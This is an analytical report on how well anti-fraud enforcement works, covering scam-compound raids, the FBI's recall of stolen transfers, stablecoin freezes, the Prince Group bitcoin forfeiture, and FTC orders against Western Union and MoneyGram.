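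The FBI also says it has prevented $690 million in losses by warning over 11,000 Americans that they were being defrauded. Most of this seems to come from Operation Level Up, which began in 2024 and in which investigators identify and contact people in the middle of a cryptocurrency fraud. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* credits the operation with almost 9,000 warnings and $562 million saved by April 2026. Both totals work out at about $62,000 per person. The estimate could be well off, because nobody can observe what a victim would have gone on to lose. But it is at least an estimate of losses, and even a third of the FBI's total would be $230 million, not far below the $293 million that 97 countries intercepted in First Light.

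### How the results compare with losses

The $293 million intercepted in First Light is about 0.07% of the $442 billion that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates people lose in a year, or about six hours of losses. INTERPOL calls the $442 billion only "one estimate", as Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* points out, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, First Light would have intercepted less than 1% of a year's losses.

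Some press reports make police recoveries look larger than they are. INTERPOL said it had supported member countries in more than 1,500 fraud cases since 2024, with "lost assets valued at USD 1.1 billion". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams* reported these victims' losses as $1.1 billion recovered.

A better guide is the FBI complaint centre's yearly total of losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, the main business of the South East Asian compounds. Reported losses rose from $3.96 billion in 2023 to $5.8 billion in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2025. The US strike force against scam centres began only in November 2025, so these figures are a baseline for judging it. The 2026 total will need careful interpretation, because more publicity could bring in more complaints, and the fall in bitcoin's price could make fake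 cryptocurrency investments harder to sell regardless of police action.

Recent figures from Africa are not encouraging. INTERPOL reports that four of its recent operations there led to more than 1,500 arrests and recovered over $100 million, but the continent's recorded losses more than doubled at around the same time, perhaps partly because of better reporting.

### The raids near Mumbai

From 2013, callers claiming to work for the IRS, the US tax agency, threatened Americans with arrest unless they paid a tax debt at once. In early October 2016, police in Thane, next to Mumbai, raided call centres that were making these calls. They detained 772 employees and formally arrested 70 of them, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, an American tax blog.

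The Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, had been receiving about 200 reports of tax scams a week. In the week after the raids it received 11, according to Don't Mess With Taxes. WTHR, an Indianapolis television station, reported that calls to the bureau about the scam fell 95% over two weeks.

This is the clearest before-and-after evidence for any raid on a fraud operation. The same organisation did the counting both times, and the drop was huge and came within days. Arrests in the United States can't explain it, because the indictment of 56 people and five Indian call centres came later, on 27 October, according to *Inspector General Comments on Indictment of Alleged IRS Phone Fraud Scammers* (2016) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspectorate for the tax agency. The raids probably worked so well because a few buildings near one city held most of the callers, and replacing hundreds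 of people who can talk Americans into paying takes time.

Neither report follows the count beyond two weeks, so we can't tell how long the effect lasted. Call centres that escaped the raids may have gone quiet until the police lost interest. Officials didn't think the scam was over. The US Department of Justice (2016) quoted the inspector general, J. Russell George, warning that the arrests would not bring "a total halt". Before the next filing season, TIGTA was telling taxpayers to stay on high alert, and by then it put the total stolen since 2013 at more than $61 million.

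There are also signs of displacement. The FTC reported in April 2019 that callers posing as the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, had taken $19 million in a year, more than the $17 million in reported losses to the fake tax agents in their peak year. The callers may have been different people, but their method was nearly identical. The raids therefore seem to have given Americans a real break from one scam, but another had taken its place within three years or so.

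### What happened after raids on other online crime

Researchers have measured the effects of police action more carefully for some other online crimes, where they can count offences without relying on victims to report them. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police interventions against "booters", websites that will knock somebody's internet connection offline for a small fee. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Disrupting the whole market had a longer effect. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a popular hacking forum shut the section where booters advertised, and an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of many sites cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks.

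David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni (2017) studied Operation Onymous, which closed several online drug markets in November 2014. Many dealers gave up soon afterwards, but drug prices didn't rise, which suggests that buyers had no trouble finding other sellers. The effects were limited in time and scope.

Both studies fit what happened after the large raid in Mumbai, which reduced fraud for weeks or months. But booters and drug markets rely on customers finding them, while fraudsters seek out their own victims and can start again without rebuilding a reputation. Fraudsters do, however, buy or rent bank accounts, web addresses and stolen data, which makes the Argentine supply network an attractive target. Police could also test an operation's effect cheaply by tracking the price of a rented bank account. If the price rises after the operation and stays high, the operation has made fraud harder.

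### Where the scam centres went

Governments in South East Asia have repeatedly cracked down on scam centres, but the centres have mostly moved or reopened. Lao authorities gave operators in the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, a casino enclave on the Mekong, until 25 August 2024 to shut down. Police arrested 771 people there that month, but announcing the deadline also gave others time to leave.

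In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet supplies to the Myanmar border towns where many scam compounds are, and local militias released about 7,000 people. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park and said it had detained 2,198 people. GI-TOC had put the site's population at about 30,000 a year earlier, so the army caught perhaps one in fourteen. Most of the others had already left or escaped.

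Cambodia has arrested and expelled prominent bosses, including Chen, but has also attracted operators from elsewhere. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who allegedly managed the Shunda compound in Myanmar. Security Boulevard's *FBI and International Agencies Shut Down Scam Centers, Arrest 276 People* (2026) reports that the two were trying to open another compound in Cambodia.

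Others have moved farther away. INTERPOL now detects compounds in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, according to ThePrint. First Light found two linked scam centres in hotels in Palau, a Pacific country of about 18,000 people. *Singapore agencies join INTERPOL anti-fraud operation* (Yusof, 2026) reports hundreds of arrests at centres in Sri Lanka.

Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney who founded the strike force, says the centres are moving across the globe "because they know we're coming for them", in remarks published as Grabien's *U.S. Atty. Jeanine Pirro Announces DoJ Crackdown on Chinese-Run Scam Compounds*. Some of the movement is surely a response to enforcement, but profitable businesses also expand without that pressure, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime gave both explanations in 2025. If the syndicates are only relocating, the total number of people in compounds should hold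 steady as the old sites empty, whereas if they are expanding, the old sites should stay full and the total should rise. UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, still puts that total at 300,000 or more, but the figure appears to rest on a UN human rights report from February, so it can't show the effect of raids later in the year.

Scam centres can relocate easily because they need so little. Amerhauser and Goodwin compare their managers to those of a multinational company, who see an opening in a new country, hire locally or bring people in, and start work. Unlike drug traffickers, who have to secure territory and supply routes, scammers mostly need an internet connection. But a compound holding thousands of captives can't hide, so it also needs powerful people to ignore it, and it can't take their protection along when it moves. Raids probably do the most lasting damage when they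 remove that protection. If the protectors stay in place, a raid may close the compound only until attention moves on.

When syndicates move, they still lose equipment, trained staff and victims they were halfway through defrauding. If a raid stops a centre for two months, the people it would have contacted in that time are better off, unless another centre contacts them instead.

### Workers who are both offenders and victims

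Police who raid a compound can't easily tell the people who came to commit fraud from those who answered an advertisement for a technical job in Thailand and had their passports taken. Many fall between the two, such as a person who knew the job was dishonest but didn't know he couldn't leave, or a captive who became a supervisor.

Under anti-trafficking law, states usually shouldn't punish people for crimes their traffickers forced them to commit. The South East Asian states' own trafficking treaty commits them only to considering this. Applying the principle requires somebody to interview each person, often through an interpreter, while the police are trying to process hundreds of detainees. Deporting everybody is quicker, but it treats captives as immigration offenders, sends willing fraudsters home without a trial, and scatters the witnesses.

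Those witnesses matter for fraud as well as for trafficking. A worker can say who gave the orders, which scripts the team used, which wallets received the money and which victims were still sending money when the police arrived. A worker who expects prison has good reason to keep quiet. US prosecutors seem to have taken this approach with Shunda. According to Fox News, they charged the alleged managers, one of whom they accuse of physically punishing workers, and treated the workers as trafficking victims.

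A high arrest total may also mean that police mostly caught victims, if they count forced workers as arrests. INTERPOL doesn't say how many of First Light's 5,811 arrests were of forced workers. The FBI's count of over 2,200 trafficked workers returned home is a better measure of success. Those rescues may be the most certain achievement of the 2026 raids, although they amount to less than 1% of the people UNICRI thinks the compounds hold.

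### What would be left to raid?

AI could leave far fewer people for raids to find. Gressel and colleagues described a 300-person operation in Myanmar that would shrink to about 40 people if AI replaced everyone who did the early chatting. That many fit in a large house, which is far less conspicuous than a compound. Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that centres in apartments and villas are already more discreet and quicker to move.

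Such a centre would also recover faster. After the raids near Mumbai, the gangs had to find and train hundreds of new callers. A group that keeps its instructions for the model, its fake profiles and its victims' chat histories online could resume from another country the same evening, if somebody with the passwords was still free. A raid might then interrupt the fraud for days, rather than the weeks or months it used to.

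Each arrest would matter more, though, because the people left would be managers, technicians, launderers and the senior staff who take over when a victim is ready to pay. They are much harder to replace than people who type from scripts. Police would still find phones, servers and payment records. Some of the equipment is hard to hide or has few suppliers. During May's Disruption Week, companies took down servers and hosting used by the scam networks, and ProPakistani reports that SpaceX has suspended more than 7,000 Starlink satellite internet terminals in Myanmar. An AI-run centre also needs an internet connection, though a centre smaller than today's compounds may be able to use an ordinary broadband line that nobody would think to cut.

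Police would therefore have to choose targets differently. Today they can often find a compound from satellite pictures or the accounts of workers who escape. With few workers and no captives, those leads would disappear, and investigations would more often start with money, as the one into the 20-year-old in Thailand did. His wallet handled $122.5 million, and he could have run it from anywhere with a phone signal.

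## Can stolen money be stopped after the victim has paid?

Stolen money usually passes through several accounts before the thief can spend it, and at most of them someone has the power to hold it. Police have built recall systems to act in the short time before the money is spent. They ask a bank to freeze it immediately, before they seek formal legal assistance.

### Where the money is, hour by hour

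Suppose a retired man in Ohio has fallen in love with a woman he met online. On a Monday morning he wires $60,000 to pay the "taxes" on her inheritance. The timings are illustrative, and real launderers can be much faster.

| Time after payment | Where the money is | Who can still hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Before it leaves | His account in Ohio | His own bank |
| First 3 hours | A money mule's account in Texas | The Texas bank |
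| 3 to 24 hours | $50,000 is on its way to Hong Kong, and the mule has withdrawn $10,000 | A bank handling the wire, but nobody can hold the cash |
| 24 to 48 hours | A company's account in Hong Kong | The Hong Kong bank |
| 48 to 72 hours | A cryptocurrency exchange, which has converted it into Tether | The exchange |
| After 72 hours | A private wallet | The company that issues Tether |
| Later | Bitcoin in another private wallet | Nobody, until it reaches an exchange |

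Once the wire has left, the man's bank can only ask for the money back. The Texas bank may hesitate, because its own customer could sue it for returning the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore tells victims to get both a recall and a letter of indemnity from their bank. The letter is a promise to cover the other bank's losses if the recall turns out to be a mistake.

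A wire transfer to Hong Kong is easier to stop before it arrives. Banks send most international payment instructions through a network called Swift, whose tracking system can automatically halt a payment in transit when a bank reports it as suspicious. Once the money arrives, only the receiving bank in Hong Kong can hold it.

The first four rows of the table don't apply to many victims of fake investments. These victims buy cryptocurrency themselves and send it straight to the fraudster's wallet, so there is no receiving bank to call. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, links cryptocurrency to $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

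### The FBI's Recovery Asset Team

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in February 2018 to get transfers frozen. A victim files a complaint online, and software passes the promising ones to the team. Staff check that a complaint is complete and involves enough money, then send the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and ask for a freeze. If the money has already moved, they try the next bank, which they call the "second hop". They then tell the local FBI office how the bank responded.

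A contact inside the receiving bank helps. In August 2025, two home buyers sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. They reported it to their own bank, and their real lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank. The FBI's team got an answer from it, and the whole sum was still in the account.

For transfers abroad, the team uses the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, alerting the FBI's attaché in the country concerned and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN contacts its foreign counterpart, which decides what to do under its own country's law. FinCEN (2026) says it "encourages" foreign authorities to stop and return the money, but it can't order them to. The chances of recovering the money are best when victims report within 72 hours.

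The FBI publishes the results every year. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from earlier annual reports, and the foreign figures for 2025 come partly from subtracting domestic losses from the total.

| Year | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,303 | $463 million | $380 million | 82% |
| 2021 | 1,726 | $443 million | $328 million | 74% |
| 2022 | 2,838 | $591 million | $433 million | 73% |
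| 2023 | 3,008 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| 2024 | 3,020 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| 2025, domestic transfers | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| 2025, foreign transfers | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |

The team freezes more money than it used to, but a smaller share of the money it tries to freeze. For domestic transfers, the only kind counted in 2022, the share fell from 73% that year to 61%. Launderers may be moving money faster, or the team may be taking on harder cases. The FBI describes a growing number of account takeovers, in which criminals get into a victim's account and send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at many banks.

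A 52% success rate abroad is higher than the slow pace of formal legal assistance would suggest, but it applies only to a select group of cases. *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), published by ALTA, a trade association of American title insurers, listed the conditions for foreign cases at the time. The wire had to be at least $50,000 and less than 72 hours old, and the bank had to have already sent a Swift recall. The average foreign case in 2025 involved about $1 million, so the process does little for the typical victim, who loses about $500 according to Gallup.

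Frozen money must also be returned to the victim. FinCEN reports that since 2015 its programme has helped stop $1.8 billion abroad and return just over $1 billion of it to 5,790 victims. Some of the rest may still be returned. Combining that share with the FBI's 52% suggests that victims recover very roughly 30 cents of each dollar in the foreign transfers that investigators pursue.

Investigators don't pursue most reported losses. The $679 million frozen in 2025 is about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. Victims aged 60 and over do worst. They reported losing $7.7 billion, of which $33 million was frozen, less than half of one per cent. Companies that pay a fake invoice tend to use a wire and find out when the real supplier complains. An older victim of a romance or investment fraud may have been paying in cryptocurrency for months.

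### INTERPOL's stop-payment requests

Other countries can use I-GRIP, INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments. INTERPOL's *Financial crime initiatives* describes a pilot during a 2021 operation against online fraud, and the system began in 2022. Police in the victim's country send a request through INTERPOL's network to police in the country where the money went. The police or financial intelligence unit there then asks the bank to hold the money.

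INTERPOL has no power over banks, so the receiving country needs its own law that allows money to be held at short notice. Payment Expert (2025) reports that Gibraltar, for example, combines I-GRIP with its financial intelligence unit's power to order a suspension.

The best-documented success is from Singapore. According to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*, a commodities firm there got an email on 15 July 2024 from an address slightly different from its supplier's, asking it to pay into a new account in Timor-Leste. The firm sent $42.3 million on 19 July and discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier said it hadn't been paid. Singapore's police sent an I-GRIP request. Vumetric's *INTERPOL Recovers $41 Million in Largest Ever BEC Scam in Singapore* (2024) reports that the authorities found $39 million and froze the account a day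 later.

That was well outside the 72 hours, so the firm was lucky. It had paid on a Friday, and a weekend took up two of the four days. Timor-Leste has about 1.4 million people and few banks, which probably made it hard to move $42 million out of the country quickly, whereas the same sum sent to Hong Kong might have been moved on by Monday.

Cases like this don't give a success rate unless we also know how many requests failed. Finextra's *Sibos* reports that an INTERPOL officer told a banking conference he couldn't yet release figures on the system's use. INTERPOL publishes the total intercepted in its yearly operations, but that includes money that police stopped in other ways.

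### Freezing a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Tether is the largest, and USDC, from the American company Circle, is second. Unlike bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer that can freeze coins by adding a wallet's address to a blocklist in the coin's software. The coins in that wallet can then no longer move. The company behind Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue the same amount to the police or to a victim.

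Courts can order a stablecoin issuer within their jurisdiction to freeze coins, and sanctions can require it too. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires issuers licensed in the United States to be technically able to obey such orders. Tether often freezes wallets when police in any country ask, without waiting for a court order, while Circle has generally waited until it was legally required to act. The blockchain analysis company AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether from 2023 to 2025, against about $109 million by Circle.

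A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet within minutes of deciding to, but even that can be too slow. Several Tether staff have to approve each freeze, and the first approval is visible on the public blockchain. In one case AMLBot found a gap of 44 minutes between the first approval and the freeze, long enough for an owner who was watching to empty the wallet. Finding the right wallet takes much longer than freezing it. Owners can also swap a stablecoin for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

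The main objection is that a private company can lock up somebody's money with no judge, no notice and no deadline. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone said the police should have gone through formal legal assistance. People who accepted the coins in an honest sale can also lose access to them, and may have to deal with a police force on another continent to regain it.

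Warning the owner first or waiting ten months for paperwork would defeat the purpose of a freeze, but that doesn't justify freezing the money indefinitely. A freeze that expires after 30 days unless a judge confirms it would be just as fast and would give the owner a hearing. American investigators already face a similar test when they want to take the money permanently. An FBI official told Starks that agents must trace the assets and establish probable cause before they can legally seize them.

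### The Prince Group's bitcoin

The largest seizure has so far been a poor guide to what victims can expect. When US prosecutors indicted the Prince Group's Chen Zhi in October 2025, they also filed for civil forfeiture, asking a court to let the government keep the 127,271 seized bitcoin. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property itself and doesn't require a conviction, which matters because Cambodia has since sent Chen to China. The Justice Department (2025) relied on laws that cover money traceable to fraud and property involved in laundering.

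Prosecutors say that the Prince Group put fraud proceeds into LuBian, a company that mined new, "clean" bitcoin. That makes it very hard for any victim to show that their money went into these coins. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the coins left LuBian in an apparent hack in 2020 and didn't move again until mid-2024. Some of the frauds that prosecutors describe in most detail happened in 2021 and 2022, so money from those victims can't have paid for these coins.

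Within five months of the announcement, the Justice Department had rejected many of the victims' claims, often for lack of evidence connecting them to the bitcoin. One lawyer, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing dozens of former scam workers and found almost nothing that would help. Victims' lawyers also fear that the government will put the coins in its planned national bitcoin reserve.

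Florida Bulldog (2026) reports that hundreds of people who hold court judgments against Iran for terrorist attacks, worth $23.2 billion in all, also want the coins and say that LuBian was partly Iranian. In March 2026 a New York federal court allowed a group of 9/11 claimants to pursue the bitcoin, according to the case listing in Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025). The $23.2 billion in judgments is nearly three times what the coins were worth in mid-2026, so if the judgment holders win, there may be nothing left for people defrauded by the Prince Group.

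Chen is also contesting the case. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* reports that on 10 March his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss it and to make the government explain how it got the bitcoin. Prosecutors replied that Chen has no standing to object. The government hasn't explained how it got the bitcoin, and a Chinese agency has accused it of carrying out the 2020 hack. ICIJ found that a photograph in the indictment, supposedly showing the group's violence, came from a Mongolian web post about an unrelated accident.

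At the end of June 2026 the government was still asking the judge to make Chen and the Prince Group answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026). Such questions usually test whether someone has a genuine claim to the property, an early stage of a forfeiture case. Victims can apply for a share only after the court approves the forfeiture, as The Rage explains. The FBI's $17 billion in seizures, most of which is probably this bitcoin, is therefore a poor measure of repayment.

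### Robbed or persuaded?

A person whose wallet is hacked still owns what the thief took, but someone tricked into sending money may, in law, have given up ownership and have only a claim against the scammer. ICIJ reports that the Justice Department used this argument against victims in another case in February 2026, writing that their transfers "were made voluntarily nonetheless". This appears to be the case over $225 million in Tether, which Baker McKenzie (2025) describes as a record Secret Service seizure. If so, the victims were still arguing over whether they had any right to the coins more than two years after Tether froze them in November 2023.

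The department has a sound reason for its position. If victims could claim seized money as owners, those with good lawyers and tidy records would get it first. Under the alternative, remission, officials share out forfeited money among everyone who can prove a loss. But remission is at the government's discretion and comes at the end of a process that can take years. Some victims' groups are campaigning for a law that would reserve seized fraud proceeds for victims, which would still divide the money fairly but remove the government's discretion.

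The cryptocurrency exchange Binance has a simpler claim than victims who were tricked into paying. North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from it in October 2026, and about a month later the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced an action over $1.1 billion of that. Binance also has to wait for a court, but it is a single victim with complete records, and nobody can argue that it handed the money over willingly.

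Where victims do get money back, the amounts vary enormously:

- OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency, took $4 billion between 2014 and 2019. The Block's *US Justice Department opens claims for victims of $4 billion OneCoin fraud* (2026) reports that victims could apply for a share of just over $40 million from April 2026, about 1% of the total.
- For AirBit Club, another cryptocurrency scheme, the Justice Department has forfeited more than $400 million for victims.
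- In a business email fraud that cost companies $8 million, the Justice Department seized the offender's bitcoin, sold it and compensated the victims.
- In Britain, about 16,000 Chinese victims may get back their original money plus interest, but none of the rise in value of 61,000 seized bitcoin, after an October ruling described in U.Today's *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case*.

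The Justice Department says it has returned more than $12 billion to victims of all crimes since 2000. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion.

### Does it matter who did the persuading?

A bank can freeze a transfer without knowing how the fraudster deceived the victim. FinCEN asks for a summary of the fraud, but to stop the money it needs the account numbers, the banks, the date and the amount. It needs the same details whether the victim was deceived by a person or a language model. Even in the Arup deepfake case, the police could have asked banks to freeze the receiving accounts if the employee had checked with head office sooner.

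AI affects how soon victims realise they are being defrauded. Of the 3,780 people whom the FBI's Operation Level Up warned in 2025, 78% didn't know. Many find out only when they try to withdraw their "profits" and the fraudsters demand taxes and fees. By then a recall might recover the last payment, but the earlier ones are months old.

Keeping a victim calm after payment used to take a worker's time. At 20 cents for an AI conversation, a fraudster can afford to reassure every victim for another week by sending a photograph from the airport or an excuse about a delayed transfer. Three days of delay is enough to outlast the period when FinCEN has its best chance of recovering the money. Another fraudster may then offer to recover the loss for a fee, which is again advance-fee fraud.

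The FBI could test whether AI delays victims in discovering fraud by comparing the gap between the last payment and the complaint in AI-related cases with the same gap in similar frauds. Its complaint form asks for transaction dates, and it counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. The comparison would cover only victims who noticed the AI.

One early report can also protect people who don't yet know they are being scammed. In March 2025 the FBI's team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was also being deceived and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

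## What happened when payment companies that fraudsters relied on were punished?

Police who recall stolen transfers have to start again with every victim, but regulators can act against the company that carried the transfers. A payment chokepoint is a payment service that many frauds depend on and few firms control. If such a firm turns fraudsters away, it disrupts all of those frauds at once, wherever the offenders live. US authorities have acted against the two largest money-transfer companies and a Cambodian payments group. The most careful measurements come from a related trade, the sale of counterfeit goods through spam email.

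### Buying pills to find the bank

In 2011 a group of computer scientists, based mainly at the University of California, San Diego, followed spam emails to the shops they advertised and ordered medicines, copied software and imitation watches. Card records showed which bank collected each payment. Only 13 banks handled the 76 orders that went through, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam.

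A seller that takes cards needs an account at an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through the Visa or Mastercard network. If the customer disputes the charge and the seller has disappeared, the acquiring bank bears the loss. Banks that accept risky sellers therefore commonly hold back 10% of the sellers' takings for three to six months. A seller whose account closes may need weeks to find another bank and can lose the money held back, sometimes more than $1 million, whereas a spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars.

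*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured what happened when sellers' payment accounts closed. Over two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programmes, 25 for medicines and 15 for copied software. They succeeded with 429, and 30 banks received the payments. Meanwhile, brand owners were also placing test orders and complaining to the card networks, which could fine an acquiring bank that kept serving the seller. The researchers learned the dates of about 170 complaints, and in nearly every case the account disappeared within 30 days.

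| Researchers' next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never went through | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but across both trades they barely changed the share who stopped taking cards altogether. Among software sellers, six of the 16 accounts that drew a complaint had no successor, compared with eight of the other 44. Among medicine sellers, four of the 32 accounts that drew a complaint had no successor, compared with 26 of the other 141, so complaints don't seem to have made these sellers more likely to stop.

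Software sellers did worse because one large software maker complained about all of them, and then about each new account they opened. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers to stop sending customers while it looked for a bank. At least two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no standing to complain, although a forum user wrote soon after the November message that all the software programmes had closed.

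Medicine sellers faced less consistent pressure, though one of their spammers wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also put off real customers. Many disguised their payments, and the share of medicine payments with a false label, such as cosmetics or groceries, rose from about 10% at the start of the study to about 70% by the end. Some programmes that lost their card accounts turned to Western Union and direct debits from customers' bank accounts.

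Fraud is harder to attack in this way than a shop is. A shop has to serve strangers, so anybody can find its bank by placing an order costing a few tens of dollars. Card payments are also reversible, which puts the bank's own money at risk, but advance-fee fraudsters have usually asked for payments that the victim can't reverse.

### A few hundred shops

For years, fraudsters often had victims pay by money transfer. The victim hands cash to a shop acting as an agent for Western Union or MoneyGram, and somebody can collect it minutes later from another agent abroad. According to the FTC (2009), agents often paid out without checking identification, or accepted false driving licence details.

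Western Union knew a lot about the fraud it carried, because victims reported it. According to the FTC's notice *Western Union settlement*, the company received more than 550,000 complaints between January 2004 and August 2015. Marx's *Consumer Corner* column for the older people's organisation AARP reports, from the FTC's lawsuit, that the complaints covered $632.7 million, or about $1,148 each, and included 44,588 about romance fraud and 71,296 about loans that required an advance fee. The FTC believed that these were a small part of the total, since most victims never complained to the company.

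A small share of agents paid out most of the money, at MoneyGram as well as at Western Union:

| Company and place | Agents with the most complaints | Share of agents | Share of reported fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoneyGram, Canada, 2008 | 131 of more than 1,200 | about 11% | over 95% |
| Western Union, Mexico, 2012 | 137 of 17,710 | 0.8% | over 80% |
| Western Union, Nigeria, 2014 | 269 of about 5,208 | 5% | over 84% |

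Some of these agents worked with the fraudsters for a cut of the money. In 2004 Western Union's security department proposed suspending any agent that paid out 15 transfers reported as fraud within 120 days. The company didn't adopt the rule, which the FTC announcement says would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents by 2012. Nigeria was on FATF's blacklist until 2006, and FTC lawyers alleged that Western Union had rarely if ever dropped an agent there for fraud by October 2015.

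In January 2017 Western Union admitted to aiding and abetting wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $586 million, roughly a tenth of a year's revenue. Much of this money has reached victims, unlike the Prince Group's bitcoin. In 2020 the FTC announced refunds of $153 million to 109,000 people, and later that year another $147 million to 33,000 people. Both rounds covered everything the recipients could show they had lost. A money-transfer company records who sent each payment, when and how much, so these victims could prove their claims far more easily than people whose cryptocurrency passed through a dozen wallets.

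### What Western Union had to do

The settlement came with a court order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2017), which defines "consumer" as any person, worldwide, who sends a money transfer. The Pennsylvania court's order therefore protects a Norwegian who sends money to Ghana through Western Union, without a treaty or a request between governments. Western Union may not carry a transfer that it knows, or reasonably should know, results from fraud. It must also block recipients who have been the subject of a complaint.

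The order's most specific rules concern agents, and they work by counting complaints:

| Complaints about one agent location | What Western Union must do |
|---|---|
| Two in 30 days | Investigate, and suspend the location if this takes more than 14 days |
| Five in 60 days, if they make up at least 5% of its payouts | Suspend it at once and investigate |
| Fifteen in 60 days, whatever its size | Suspend it at once and investigate |

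Western Union must drop a location that turns out to be complicit. Its security department had proposed the same limit of 15 complaints in 2004, but over a period twice as long. The limit matters most for busy locations, where 15 frauds might be less than 1% of payouts. If complaints about a bank branch concern transfers paid straight into customers' accounts, Western Union must block those accounts but doesn't have to suspend the branch immediately.

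Western Union must also apply stricter identity checks to transfers going to "elevated fraud countries", and hold suspicious ones above certain amounts until the sender confirms that they are genuine. A country joins this list permanently if, in any quarter, it accounts for at least 1% of the value of all fraud complaints to Western Union worldwide, counting either money sent from it or money received there. Based on average complaints from 2004 to 2015, the threshold would be about $136,000 a quarter. Nigeria's reported fraud in 2014 was about $3.1 million, nearly six times the threshold for a full year.

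Victims are entitled to a refund only if they ask before anyone has collected the money, or if the company or its agent broke the company's own anti-fraud procedures. Even when a victim gets no refund, the complaint helps police link small losses. About once a month, Western Union must send its complaints, with the recipient's name and the place of payout, to an FTC database that police in several countries use.

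For three years, an independent auditor had unrestricted access to the company's records, staff and premises. The auditor reported to the FTC, which had to keep the reports confidential.

### What MoneyGram did with its order

MoneyGram had been under similar rules since 2009, when it paid $18 million to settle FTC charges. That case rested partly on an FTC survey in which at least 79% of MoneyGram transfers of $1,000 or more from the United States to Canada over four months of 2007 were the result of fraud. The FTC alleged that the company had ignored warnings from police and its own staff, and had disciplined or fired some employees who raised concerns. The 2009 order covered only transfers sent from the United States or Canada.

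In 2018 the FTC accused MoneyGram of breaking a 2009 order that required it to guard against fraud. According to the FTC, the company set its limits for suspending agents so high that they could process a great deal of fraud first. It punished small family shops but did not restrict one large chain until mid-2013, although that chain had drawn more complaints than any other agent in the world. At some of the chain's locations, as much as half of the transfer activity was fraudulent. Then, for 18 months in 2015 and 2016, the software meant to block known fraudsters malfunctioned.

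MoneyGram processed at least $125 million in additional fraudulent transfers between April 2015 and October 2016, according to the Justice Department's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*, and its penalty was $125 million. MoneyGram earned only fees on these transfers, so the penalty left it with a loss, but it came two years after the fraud. The revised order extended protection to consumers worldwide (FTC, 2018).

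MoneyGram logged 295,775 fraud complaints from January 2013 to April 2018, about 4,600 a month. Western Union, a larger company with no FTC order at the time, had averaged about 3,900 a month in the earlier period. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the 2009 order required MoneyGram to record complaints. Still, it offers no evidence that four to nine years under that order had made it hard for fraudsters to collect stolen money through MoneyGram.

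Large agents are a weak point because the transfer company depends on their business. In 2022 the FTC sued Walmart, whose stores offer money transfers. *Scam Victims Have Until Aug. 31 to Claim Western Union Refunds* (Consumers' Checkbook) reports more than 176,000 complaints about transfers there between 2013 and 2018. The FTC alleged that for years Walmart's practice was to pay out transfers even to suspected fraudsters. Walmart settled in 2025 for $10 million.

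### Did fraud fall?

Fraud probably fell at Western Union. When the company settled, it said the value of reported fraud in its consumer transfers had dropped by more than 60% since 2012. Outsiders cannot check this figure against the auditor's reports, which are confidential. The drop also came before the settlement order, though the company was already under investigation and spending much more on compliance. A proper test would compare complaints per million transfers at Western Union, MoneyGram and smaller rivals, year by year. The companies and the FTC have most of the data.

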